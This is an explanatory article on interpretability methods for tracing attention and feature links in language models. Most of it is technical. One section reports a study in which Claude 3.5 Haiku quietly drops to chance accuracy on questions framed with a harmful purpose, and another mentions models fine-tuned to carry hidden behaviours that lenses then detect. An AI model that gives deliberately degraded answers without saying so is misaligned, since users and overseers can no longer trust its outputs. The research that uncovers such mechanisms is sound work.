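Let $x_q$ be the residual stream at the receiving position and $x_k$ the residual stream at an earlier one. In the standard calculation, which *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) sets out, the head first computes a score for each such pair of positions:

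$$s_{qk} = \frac{x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The fixed matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights, and $n$ is the number of dimensions in its queries and keys (64 in GPT-2 small). A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to mix what it copies:

$$\alpha_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_{j \le q} e^{s_{qj}}}, \qquad \mathrm{output}_q = \sum_{k \le q} \alpha_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k.$$

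An attribution graph treats the weights $\alpha$ as constants, so the score does not appear anywhere in it.

### Two answers the graph leaves unexplained

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". When Ameisen and colleagues traced this answer, they found edges running from features for the token "Sally" directly to "say Sally" features and to the output. The graph therefore traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model chose that word over other earlier words, such as "visiting" or "sad". Researchers call this kind of pattern completion "induction" and already had a fair idea of how it works, so the missing explanation did little harm here.

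An attribution graph can miss why a model chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question, because no edge in the graph records how features direct attention. Asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", and to the letter itself. A model that always picked the middle option might produce much the same graph. Ameisen and colleagues also found three features that are active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. The researchers suspected that the features worked by drawing attention to the correct option.

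### Splitting the score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by splitting up the score itself. The score multiplies two residual-stream vectors together, and a sparse autoencoder can write each of them as a sum of features plus a remainder:

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i\, d_i + r_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j b_j\, d_j + r_k.$$

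Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activities of the features at the two positions, the $d$'s are their directions, and each $r$ contains the autoencoder's bias and error. Multiplying out gives

$$s_{qk} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\Big(\sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j + \sum_i a_i\, d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_k + \sum_j b_j\, r_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j + r_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_k\Big).$$

Each term in the double sum belongs to one feature at the receiving position (the query side) and one at the earlier position (the key side). The number $d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j$ works like a virtual weight, except that it raises or lowers attention instead of another feature's activity. A researcher can list the terms by size and read off the pairs that mattered most. (Some models adjust queries and keys according to their position in the text, in which case the matrix also depends on the two positions.)

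The number of terms grows with the square of the number of active features. If 200 features are active at each position, a single attention score has 40,000 terms, one for each pair of features. A prompt of 100 tokens has 5,050 pairs of positions, counting each position with itself, so one head produces about 200 million terms. Researchers therefore need to know which heads and positions are worth examining.

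For this, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributed to each edge. That is difficult in a transcoder graph, because two features may be many layers apart. With 12 heads per layer, a path can pass through any of the 12 or skip the layer, which gives $13^5$, or about 370,000, routes over five layers, even before one counts the positions in between. The researchers instead put features on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers, so that each route passes through at most one head. Head $h$'s contribution to the edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is then

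$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(d_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, d_s\big)\, \alpha^{h}_{ts}.$$

This puts the original MLPs back between the features, so edges through them are no longer exact. The alternatives the researchers tried kept the MLP steps linear, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

A word's attention weight depends on the other words' scores as well as its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Sally" has a score of 4 at the second "Aunt", of which 3 comes from features for names of aunts and uncles, and that its only competitor has a score of 1. "Sally" then gets 95% of the attention. If the text also mentioned an Aunt Ruth, and "Ruth" had a score of 4, the share for "Sally" would fall to 49%, although every term in its own score stayed the same. Explaining why a head attended to one word can therefore require looking at all the others, which Kamath and colleagues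 still do by hand.

### What the pairs revealed

For "Aunt Sally", the method found two steps. At the first "Sally", features for first names combined with features for titles on the previous word, so the heads attended to "Aunt" and copied the information that Sally is an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features only from the key side of those heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

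In the 1945 question, "correct answer" features on option B combined with features at the end of the prompt that indicate a multiple-choice answer is due. The "correct answer" features also combined with the query-side bias, so these heads seem to tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Weakening the "correct answer" features on B and adding them to A or C supported this account. Tracing how the model recognized 1945 as correct led to features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the question's wording, but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. The method therefore explains how the model selected the answer but leaves most of the fact retrieval unexplained.

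When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and when asked whether it is red, the model answers "No". Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another set does so when they clash. The first set writes features that lead to "Yes", and the second writes features that lead to "No". Adding a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence of the method one might expect, in which the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question.

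The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", again with no clear sign that the model first computed the sum. An ordinary graph would be misleading here because similar "banana" features feed both answers, and mainly the heads that carry them differ.

### Wrong answers under a harmful purpose

In preliminary work reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* in November 2025, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to a case where the model does worse than it could. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly. When they began each question with a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

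There were three possible explanations. In 93% of cases, "correct answer" features were still more active on the right option than on the wrong one, which is evidence against the first explanation, that the harmful context changed which answer the model treated as correct. The heads often attended more to the wrong option, which didn't fit the second explanation, that they still selected the right option and some later component reversed the choice.

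The third explanation fit the evidence better. A feature the researchers call "refuse-and-redirect" is active on text where the model detects harm and offers an alternative. In the heads that select the answer, this feature on the query side combines with "harm detection" features on the key side to *lower* the attention score. This counteracts the usual attention to the correct answer and leaves the two options with similar scores. The 48.1% accuracy fits this explanation well because it is close to chance, whereas a model that consistently chose the wrong option would score near zero.

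| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No harmful purpose | 100% |
| Harmful purpose | 48.1% |
| Harmful purpose, "refuse-and-redirect" turned down | 93% |
| Harmful purpose, "harm detection" turned up on the wrong option | 81% |

Turning down "refuse-and-redirect" only on the query side of some middle-layer heads also restored accuracy to 93%. This is better evidence than the overall effect, because the feature could still act everywhere else in the model. The pair's interaction was also 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. That alone would not be convincing, because a single attention score can have tens of thousands of pairs, and about one random pair in 3,000 would be that low if such interactions follow a bell curve.

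Turning down the harm features on the correct option did not consistently restore the right answer, as it should have if those features repel attention. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may spread harm detection over many layers and features. They also found that error terms interact with "refuse-and-redirect" in ways they could not characterize. The base model, before the training that turned it into an assistant, still scored 100% with the harmful statements, so later training evidently produced the behaviour, though the mechanism may have existed earlier.

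### Replacing attention with sparser parts

All of this still relies on the model's own attention heads, and a single head may do more than one thing. Several groups have therefore tried to build an attention equivalent of the transcoders used for MLPs.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), a method from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Lorsa replaces each attention layer with thousands of small heads that each write in a single direction, and keeps only the most active ones at each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace a layer's 32 original heads, with 128 active per token.

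Given the prompt "36+62=", three units carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. In automated tests on a smaller model, Lorsa units were about as interpretable as autoencoder features.

Since April 2026, Neuronpedia users have been able to make graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine Lorsa with transcoders. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presents a Dallas graph in which attention units appear as separate nodes. Selecting a unit shows the features and feature pairs that contributed most to where it attended. Readers still need these lists because Lorsa simplifies what each unit copies but leaves the query-key half, which determines where the unit attends,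 as complex as in the original heads.

An earlier paper, *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, from a 2023–24 research programme, studied the query-key half of attention directly. The researchers trained one transcoder for queries and one for keys on each of three layers of GPT-2 small. They trained them to reproduce the attention pattern, because much of the variation in queries and keys affects only scores that softmax reduces to almost nothing. With 2,400 features on each side and 12 heads, a layer has about 69 million possible combinations of query feature, key feature and head. The researchers could remove over 99.9% of these, leaving 25,000 to 51,000, and still reproduce the patterns closely. However, they could not make sense of many of the remaining pairs, and 80% to 95% of the features stopped activating during training.

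Anthropic had less success with fully replacing an attention layer. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a wide layer of simpler heads to imitate the original layer. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the results were still messy and the layer was hard to train. They also tried to rebuild attention patterns from matched pairs of simple query and key features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features didn't improve it.

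Researchers can also change the model, as with the weight-sparse transformers described earlier. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that a model with sparse attention needed 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it describes the altered model, not the original.

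### A head's role depends on the text

A trace shows only how the attention heads it picks out behaved on one prompt. In *HeadVis* (May 2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues introduced a tool for viewing a head's behaviour over a large body of text. They conclude that this behaviour rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

One attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was known to help track the length of a line of text. It also does something seemingly unrelated, which is to link the pieces of long words and of years, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs for years suggested a simple rule covering 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. A sensible list of feature pairs can therefore still suggest the wrong rule.

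The head that selects multiple-choice answers was most active on texts that contained no multiple-choice questions. It seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and copy it, for instance when the text is about to name the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think the head probably does this one general job, but they aren't fully convinced. "Answer selection" is a fair label for its role in the harm study, but turning the whole head off would probably disturb much else that the model does.

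Another head attended to a word that was misleading on its own. In a text about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had put a Zambia feature on that "a", and the later head tends to attend between places that do not belong together. In 98% of 185 test sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, the head attended from the country's name to the single foreign city more than to any other city. Changing "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia" in the original text reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced public pages for over 36,000 heads in 37 models. These pages make it easier for readers to check a head from their own trace.

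### When several heads share a job

Suppose two attention heads each carry half of the "Dallas" information to "is". A graph can show the total because the heads' outputs add up. But each head has its own softmax, so their scores can't be added into a joint score and split into pairs of features. Each head's score has to be split separately, which gives two lists of feature pairs that may make sense only together.

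It is unclear how often features are spread across several attention heads. Jermyn and colleagues trained features that could each use a mixture of heads, then restricted each feature to one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. They also found signs that heads in different layers share features. According to He and colleagues, about a quarter of their Lorsa units draw on several original heads. Yet Luger and colleagues, who include some researchers from the Jermyn study, had no confirmed example from a real language model of a behaviour that is obscure in each head and clear only when several are examined together.

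These findings are compatible because different heads can perform the same function. For example, one Lorsa unit that predicts a repeated "you" draws almost equally on two original heads, but each is a recognizable induction head by itself.

Duplication among heads also makes a trace harder to test. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to change roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, changing fewer than half as many was enough, probably because later heads otherwise compensate when the first ones stop attending to "Sally". A head may therefore have carried the answer in the original run even if switching it off changes nothing. The pairs of features show why each head attended where it did, but not what each head contributes or which heads would compensate if others were switched off.

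## Measuring links across many prompts with proxies

Each attribution graph covers only one prompt, so making them one at a time can't show how a model connects two concepts in general. Researchers therefore also use proxy measures, which stand in for causal influence without measuring it. They compute a proxy once, from the model's weights or a large body of text, and treat the result as applying to many prompts.

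### Virtual weights and interference

The obvious candidate is the virtual weight, because it is the same on every prompt. For a feature $s$ and a later feature $t$ in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), Ameisen and colleagues calculate it as

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},\; W_{\mathrm{enc},t}^{\ell_t} \Big\rangle.$$

This adds up everything $s$ writes before $t$ reads, then takes the dot product of that sum with the direction $t$ reads. It covers only links through the residual stream at a single token position, so it misses links through attention, such as one from "Texas" at the word "Dallas" to "say Austin" at the word "is".

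A bigger problem is interference, the large weights that arise when directions line up by accident. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model, and many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. Turner and colleagues report that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku join features that are never active together across millions of tokens.

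### Correcting the weights with co-activation

One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues describe two versions, for a source feature $i$ and a target feature $j$ with activities $a_i$ and $a_j$. The first is expected residual attribution (ERA), and the second is its target-weighted form (TWERA):

$$V_{ij}^{\mathrm{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\big]\, V_{ij}, \qquad V_{ij}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}.$$

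Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the tokens in a large body of text, and $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 where the target is active and 0 elsewhere. ERA is roughly the average of the edges between $i$ and $j$ over a huge number of attribution graphs, leaving out the paths through attention. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already used it in 2024. TWERA gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, because weak activity often has little to do with a feature's usual meaning.

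Suppose the target is active on 1% of tokens, always at a strength of 2, so that $\mathbb{E}[a_j] = 0.02$. If the source has an activity of 3 on those tokens, then $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j] = 0.01 \times 3 \times 2 = 0.06$. Dividing 0.06 by 0.02 recovers the source's activity of 3. With a virtual weight of 0.4, the TWERA is 1.2, which is how much the source adds to the target's input whenever the target is active. The ERA for the same pair is only 0.012, because it also averages over the 99% of tokens where the target is off.

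The next table compares this pair with three others that have the same target activity:

| Pair | Virtual weight | $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]$ | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active together | 0.4 | 0.06 | 1.2 |
| Never active together | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Source switches target off | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiny weight, very active source | 0.03 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The second row shows the problem TWERA is meant to fix. A weight of 5 would rank first in any list of raw weights, but its TWERA is 0 because the two features are never active together. For the game feature, sorting by TWERA kept sensible links, such as one to an "Ultimate frisbee" feature, and removed many unrelated ones.

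The third row shows a case where TWERA fails. In the Michael Jordan example from earlier, features for familiar names keep the "can't answer" features off. The better they do this, the less often the two are active together, so a strong inhibitory link gets the same score as interference. If the inhibition is only partial, the target stays weakly active on some tokens, but TWERA gives those tokens the least weight. A list sorted by this score therefore won't show why a model did *not* refuse.

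The pair in the fourth row outranks the first pair, despite a weight close to zero, because its source is so active. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases among the real scores. They concluded that TWERA relies heavily on the co-activation statistics and does more than remove interference. A high score may therefore reflect a shared topic more than a strong connection between the two features, so it is best to look at the raw weight as well.

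### Restricting the features instead

Ameisen and colleagues also tried looking at fewer features without correcting the virtual weights. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on the 10,000 addition problems mentioned earlier and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. The team also published a map of the 2,931 features that are prominent on these problems in the 18-layer model.

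The weights form a general version of the addition circuit that a graph shows for a single sum. Features for particular numbers feed into "lookup table" features, such as "6 + 9". The lookup table features feed into features for properties of the sum and also directly promote outputs with the right last digit.

The middle step is necessary because a feature can't detect that two numbers add to 5 by reading directly from the features for those numbers. Suppose a feature did read from them directly and was active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its input adds one part for each number, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are both above the feature's threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature would also be active on a sum of 4 or 6.

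Restricting the features worked well here, partly because the researchers already knew what each feature did on every sum. It doesn't remove all interference, because features for 36 and 57 as the first number can both pass the filter even though no prompt activates both. For a subject like refusals, someone would first have to decide which prompts to include, and a feature that matters mostly outside those prompts would be left out.

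### Effective and helpful weights in a one-layer model

The model might have a use for a weight that looks odd to a reader, so oddness alone doesn't show that the weight is interference. In August 2026, Turner and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They trained a transcoder for its MLP and wrote out the virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and output logits, about 331 million in all. They then judged the weights on two separate scales.

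A weight's **effectiveness** is how much it changes the model's predictions, in either direction. They estimate it as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit on an input $x$, and the variance uses the model's predicted probabilities $p$. For a weight that adds an amount $a$ to just one token's logit, the variance is $a^2 p(1-p)$, with $p$ now the probability of that token. Adding 5 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 therefore gives about 0.001, while adding 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 gives about 0.1. The smaller weight is more than 80 times as effective because its token had a real chance of coming next.

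A weight's **helpfulness** is how much removing it raises the model's loss. If the loss falls instead, the weight was harmful. Helpfulness is the more direct measure of whether a weight is useful, but calculating it takes a lot of compute even for a model this small.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model must predict the final "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight worsens any prediction it affects. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. Sorting by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list and puts "E" second, after "T", which is a more common continuation.

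Large weights can be informative. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on parts of Chinese characters, and these were helpful. The largest weights into a feature for line breaks in computer code came from token positions, but position also reached the feature through attention with the opposite sign, and the two effects nearly cancelled. A list that covers only the first route makes it look as if the feature depends on where in the text it is.

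Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), from a training loss of about 3.33. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The vast majority of the most effective weights were helpful, but the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful, so effectiveness alone doesn't separate the two.

The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to read a whole model from its weights. Keeping 30% of 331 million leaves about 100 million weights, over 30 times as many as the model has parameters. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average. The researchers estimate that keeping about 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still around 8 million weights for a model with one layer. They suspect that a better score wouldn't help much, and that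 they would need better units than their tokens and features. For large models, where neither of these measures scales well, they see a use for proxies that take little compute, like ERA and TWERA.

### Graphs built from features that occur together

Other methods ignore the model's weights and infer a graph from its activations alone. Each method's test may show that one concept influences another, or only that both have a common cause.

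#### Co-activation modules

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (June 2025) builds its graph for Gemma 2 2B from sparse autoencoder features on the residual stream. The researchers take the five most active features at each token and layer, and draw an edge between two features in neighbouring layers if their activities correlate above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. They then remove features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text and treat each connected group that remains as a module, such as one for China or one for capital cities.

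On a short prompt, even a correlation this high can be weak evidence that one feature affects another. If two features are active only on the word "China", their correlation is exactly 1, whether or not one affects the other. The residual stream also carries much of the same vector from one layer to the next, so a feature will often correlate with its own continuation in a later layer. Because the method compares activities at the same token, it is likely to miss a link that attention makes between two different words.

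The test of the modules is much stronger than the way they are built. The researchers switched off one module, amplified another and checked whether the model gave the matching answer. With the China module off and the Nigeria module amplified, the model answered a question about China's language with "English". These prompts had different wording from the ones used to find the modules. The average success rates were:

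| What the researchers changed | Country facts | Translation | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept (China to Nigeria) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| The relation (capital to language) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

These results show that a module as a whole affects the answer, at least for countries and translations. They are not evidence about the edges, because the researchers never tested whether changing one feature in a module changes the next. The same features listed without edges would have given the same success rates. The researchers also used co-activation only to find candidate modules, and decided which ones stood for a concept by the effects of switching them off.

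The modules contained features that a search by description would have missed. For example, none of the features in the modules from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

#### Knowledge graphs for a subject

*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (April 2026) covers a whole biology textbook. The researchers first filter out features that are just as characteristic of a history or a geology textbook. Then they connect the remaining features by how often they appear in the same sentence, paragraph or chapter. If $C_{ab}$ counts the passages that contain both features, the strength of the link is

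$$J_{ab} = \frac{C_{ab}}{C_{aa} + C_{bb} - C_{ab}}.$$

The Jaccard similarity of two features is the number of passages where both are active divided by the number where at least one is active. If feature $a$ is active in 40 passages, feature $b$ in 30, and both in 20, then at least one is active in 50, so the similarity is 20/50, or 0.4.

A second graph comes closer to showing a mechanism. It uses a transcoder between two neighbouring layers, with an arrow from one concept to another when a transcoder feature reads the first and writes to the second. In the graph for a particular sentence, both concepts and the feature must also be active. This rules out pairs that share a topic but have no path between them in the transcoder. It doesn't rule out interference or show that the original model uses the path.

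The evaluation tests whether the graphs recover the organization of the textbook, and whether the graph for a sentence is readable and relevant. Features from the same chapter are close together in the graphs, but the filter favoured features concentrated in particular chapters, so it produced part of this result. A graph of which words appear together in the book, made without any language model, would probably show the chapters too. The text causes the features to appear together, and the evaluation doesn't test whether one concept influences another. The graphs look useful as an index of which biology concepts the model has features for.

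#### Causal Concept Graphs

The name of the third method promises more. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, train a small sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium and average each feature's input over the prompt. They take the 64 most frequently active features on a set of reasoning questions and look for a matrix $W$ that predicts each feature from the others:

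$$C \approx CW.$$

Each row of $C$ holds the feature activities for one question. Two penalties push most of the entries of $W$ to zero and rule out loops, so $W$ can be drawn as a graph with arrows. A test of this graph compares the 20 concepts with the most outgoing arrows to 20 random ones. The test sets each concept's activity to zero, measures how much the downstream concepts change, and divides the change for a top-20 concept by the change for a random one. The average ratio, called the Causal Fidelity Score, is 5.65 for the graph and 1.03 for random choices.

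These numbers look like evidence of causation, but the calculation never changes anything in GPT-2. It sets an entry of $C$ to zero and recomputes $CW$. The change in concept $j$ is therefore just the activity of concept $i$ times $W_{ij}$, and averaging over the downstream concepts $D_i$ gives

$$\Delta_i = \Big(\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{j \in D_i} |W_{ij}|\Big) \sum_n c_{ni},$$

where $c_{ni}$ is the activity of concept $i$ on question $n$. This is the average strength of the concept's arrows times its total activity. The score confirms that concepts with many arrows in the graph have large effects in the same graph, which would also be true of a graph with no connection to how GPT-2 works.

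The comparison with random concepts also inflates the ratio. Many random concepts have no outgoing arrows and so no effect. In those cases, the method divides by its minimum of 0.001 and caps the result at 10. If 40% of the pairs reached the cap and the rest had an average ratio of 2.75, the score would be 5.65. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many pairs reach the cap and suggest choosing random concepts that have at least one arrow.

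A more basic objection is that all 64 features come from layer 12. A transformer computes a layer's output from earlier layers, so these features can't influence each other while the model reads a prompt. Any dependence between them must come from shared causes, either earlier in the model or in the questions themselves. Meherab and colleagues list the single layer as a limitation because reasoning probably spans several layers, but it also means that the arrows can't represent direct influences. Of the three methods, only the co-activation modules have been tested in the model itself.

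### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the model's response to small changes. Given the residual stream at some layer and token, it lists the words that this state tends to lead to, now or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

#### How it works

Nudging the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ changes the final-layer residual stream at that token and at later ones. For very small nudges, a matrix of slopes (the Jacobian) describes the change. On one prompt, this matrix mixes what a direction generally leads to with what the model happens to be doing with it there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over tokens and over a thousand ordinary texts:

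$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\, t' \ge t,\, \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

To read a state, they multiply it by this matrix and treat the result as if it were the model's final state:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into one logit per token. Making the lens takes many backward passes, one for each dimension of the residual stream on each text. After that, reading a state requires only one extra matrix multiplication.

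An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and so uses the same direction for a concept in every layer. This works well in the last layers but less well in earlier ones. Another older method, the tuned lens, trains a map at each layer to predict the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate concepts, which makes it less useful for studying multi-hop reasoning.

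The average hides effects that depend on context. If a direction raises the logit of "Austin" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average is zero and the lens won't show "Austin", even though the direction changes the logit in every context. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the average mathematically and finds that the readout mostly consists of a few concepts expected soon, so the lens may be less sensitive to concepts that matter only much later.

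#### What the workspace paper found

Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, they asked it to think of a sport and name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and the model then answered "Soccer". To see whether this was more than a prediction, they exchanged the two sports in the model's internal state. Let $V$ hold the lens directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", and let $c = V^{\dagger}h$ be the two coordinates that say how much of each the state $h$ contains ($V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$). The new state is

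$$h_{\mathrm{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two coordinates. Everything at right angles to the two directions stays the same. The model now answered "Rugby".

Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's top five outputs 88% of the time. The researchers then took a more general vector for each concept, from the model's state when someone asks about that concept, and split it into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens combination made up only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it worked 59% of the time. Swapping the remainder at the same strength worked 5% of the time.

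They use "J-space" to mean the part of the model's state that a few lens directions can describe. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, a shared space that many brain processes can read from, but they take no position on whether the model experiences anything. When they suppressed the J-space, the model stayed fluent but had more difficulty with complex internal reasoning.

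The lens is defined by effects on output words, so it isn't surprising that its directions control which word the model reports. The difference between 59% and 5% is more informative, since both parts came from the same concept vector. This experiment tests whether the model can report a concept, but not whether it uses the concept to work something out.

The readings also depend on the layer. Barez and colleagues note that in Sonnet 4.5 the readings are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. Readings from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from the last few layers mainly show the next word.

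### Corrections to the lens

Early layers may look noisy because they contain nothing to read, or because the lens reads them badly. In *R-lens*, Blank and colleagues (2026) argue that the lens is at fault, because errors build up as the calculation works back from the last layer. To address this, they replace the ordinary slopes with the rules of relevance propagation, which also underlie the RelP method described earlier.

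The R-lens can show a concept many layers earlier than the J-lens. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, on the word "sushi", while the J-lens first shows it at layer 14. For a prompt about the sport Michael Jordan plays, "basketball" appears at layer 4 with the R-lens and at layer 20 with the J-lens. The advantage generally grows with model size, and the R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models studied.

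Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a further version, the J++ lens, in an October 2026 research update from Anthropic. Some tokens contribute very noisy slopes to the average. The method sorts the model's states into clusters, computes a separate matrix $J_{\ell,i}$ for each cluster $i$, and combines them with learned weights:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_i w_{\ell,i}\, J_{\ell,i}.$$

In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters with poor readings. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens rules and filters out meaningless tokens. It showed intermediate concepts more reliably than either of the other two lenses.

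*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains how the weights are learned. Each training question has a known intermediate step, and the weights are chosen so that the lens shows it. For example, the step is "heart" when the question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. A lens tuned to show the steps people expect may be worse at revealing when a model takes different ones. However, the version described in the paper has only eight weights per layer, which leaves it little room to memorize particular answers.

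Their own experiment is a fairer test because it has nothing to do with those questions. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to have various hidden behaviours, then used the lenses to turn the resulting weight changes into words. The J++ lens did better than the logit lens in all 12 settings, and put a word for the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of them. The plain J-lens often did better within single layers but rarely when they combined layers, because it kept raising the same unrelated words.

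The plain J-lens may not be worth using on older, smaller models. *J-Lens*, a replication attempt on GPT-2, found that the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one.

Even with these corrections, the lens reads only single tokens. When a model seems to have used "black hole" as an intermediate step, the lens may show only "black", which would also fit "black coffee". Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, have the model complete such fragments into whole phrases, then score each phrase against the original state. On questions with a hidden intermediate phrase, this method ranked the right phrase in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens. When they added the right phrase to the candidates, the rate rose to between 80% and 99%, so most failures occurred because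 the right phrase was not among the candidates.

Letting the model propose phrases is risky because it processes the prompt again and might infer "black hole" for the first time then. Scoring against the original state is meant to prevent this. Gong and colleagues also swapped the phrases inside the model and found that the answers changed as predicted, which is better evidence.

### Why a readable concept may not be a used one

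The J-lens can show "Texas" while the model processes the Dallas prompt, but it doesn't show where "Texas" came from or what happened to it next. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithm. The J-lens finds variables, so to find a link between two concepts, someone has to change one and see whether the other changes.

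A concept can also be present without affecting what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" at several layers, but the model went on copying the sentence. When they told models to ignore a concept, the concept still appeared more often than when they hadn't mentioned it.

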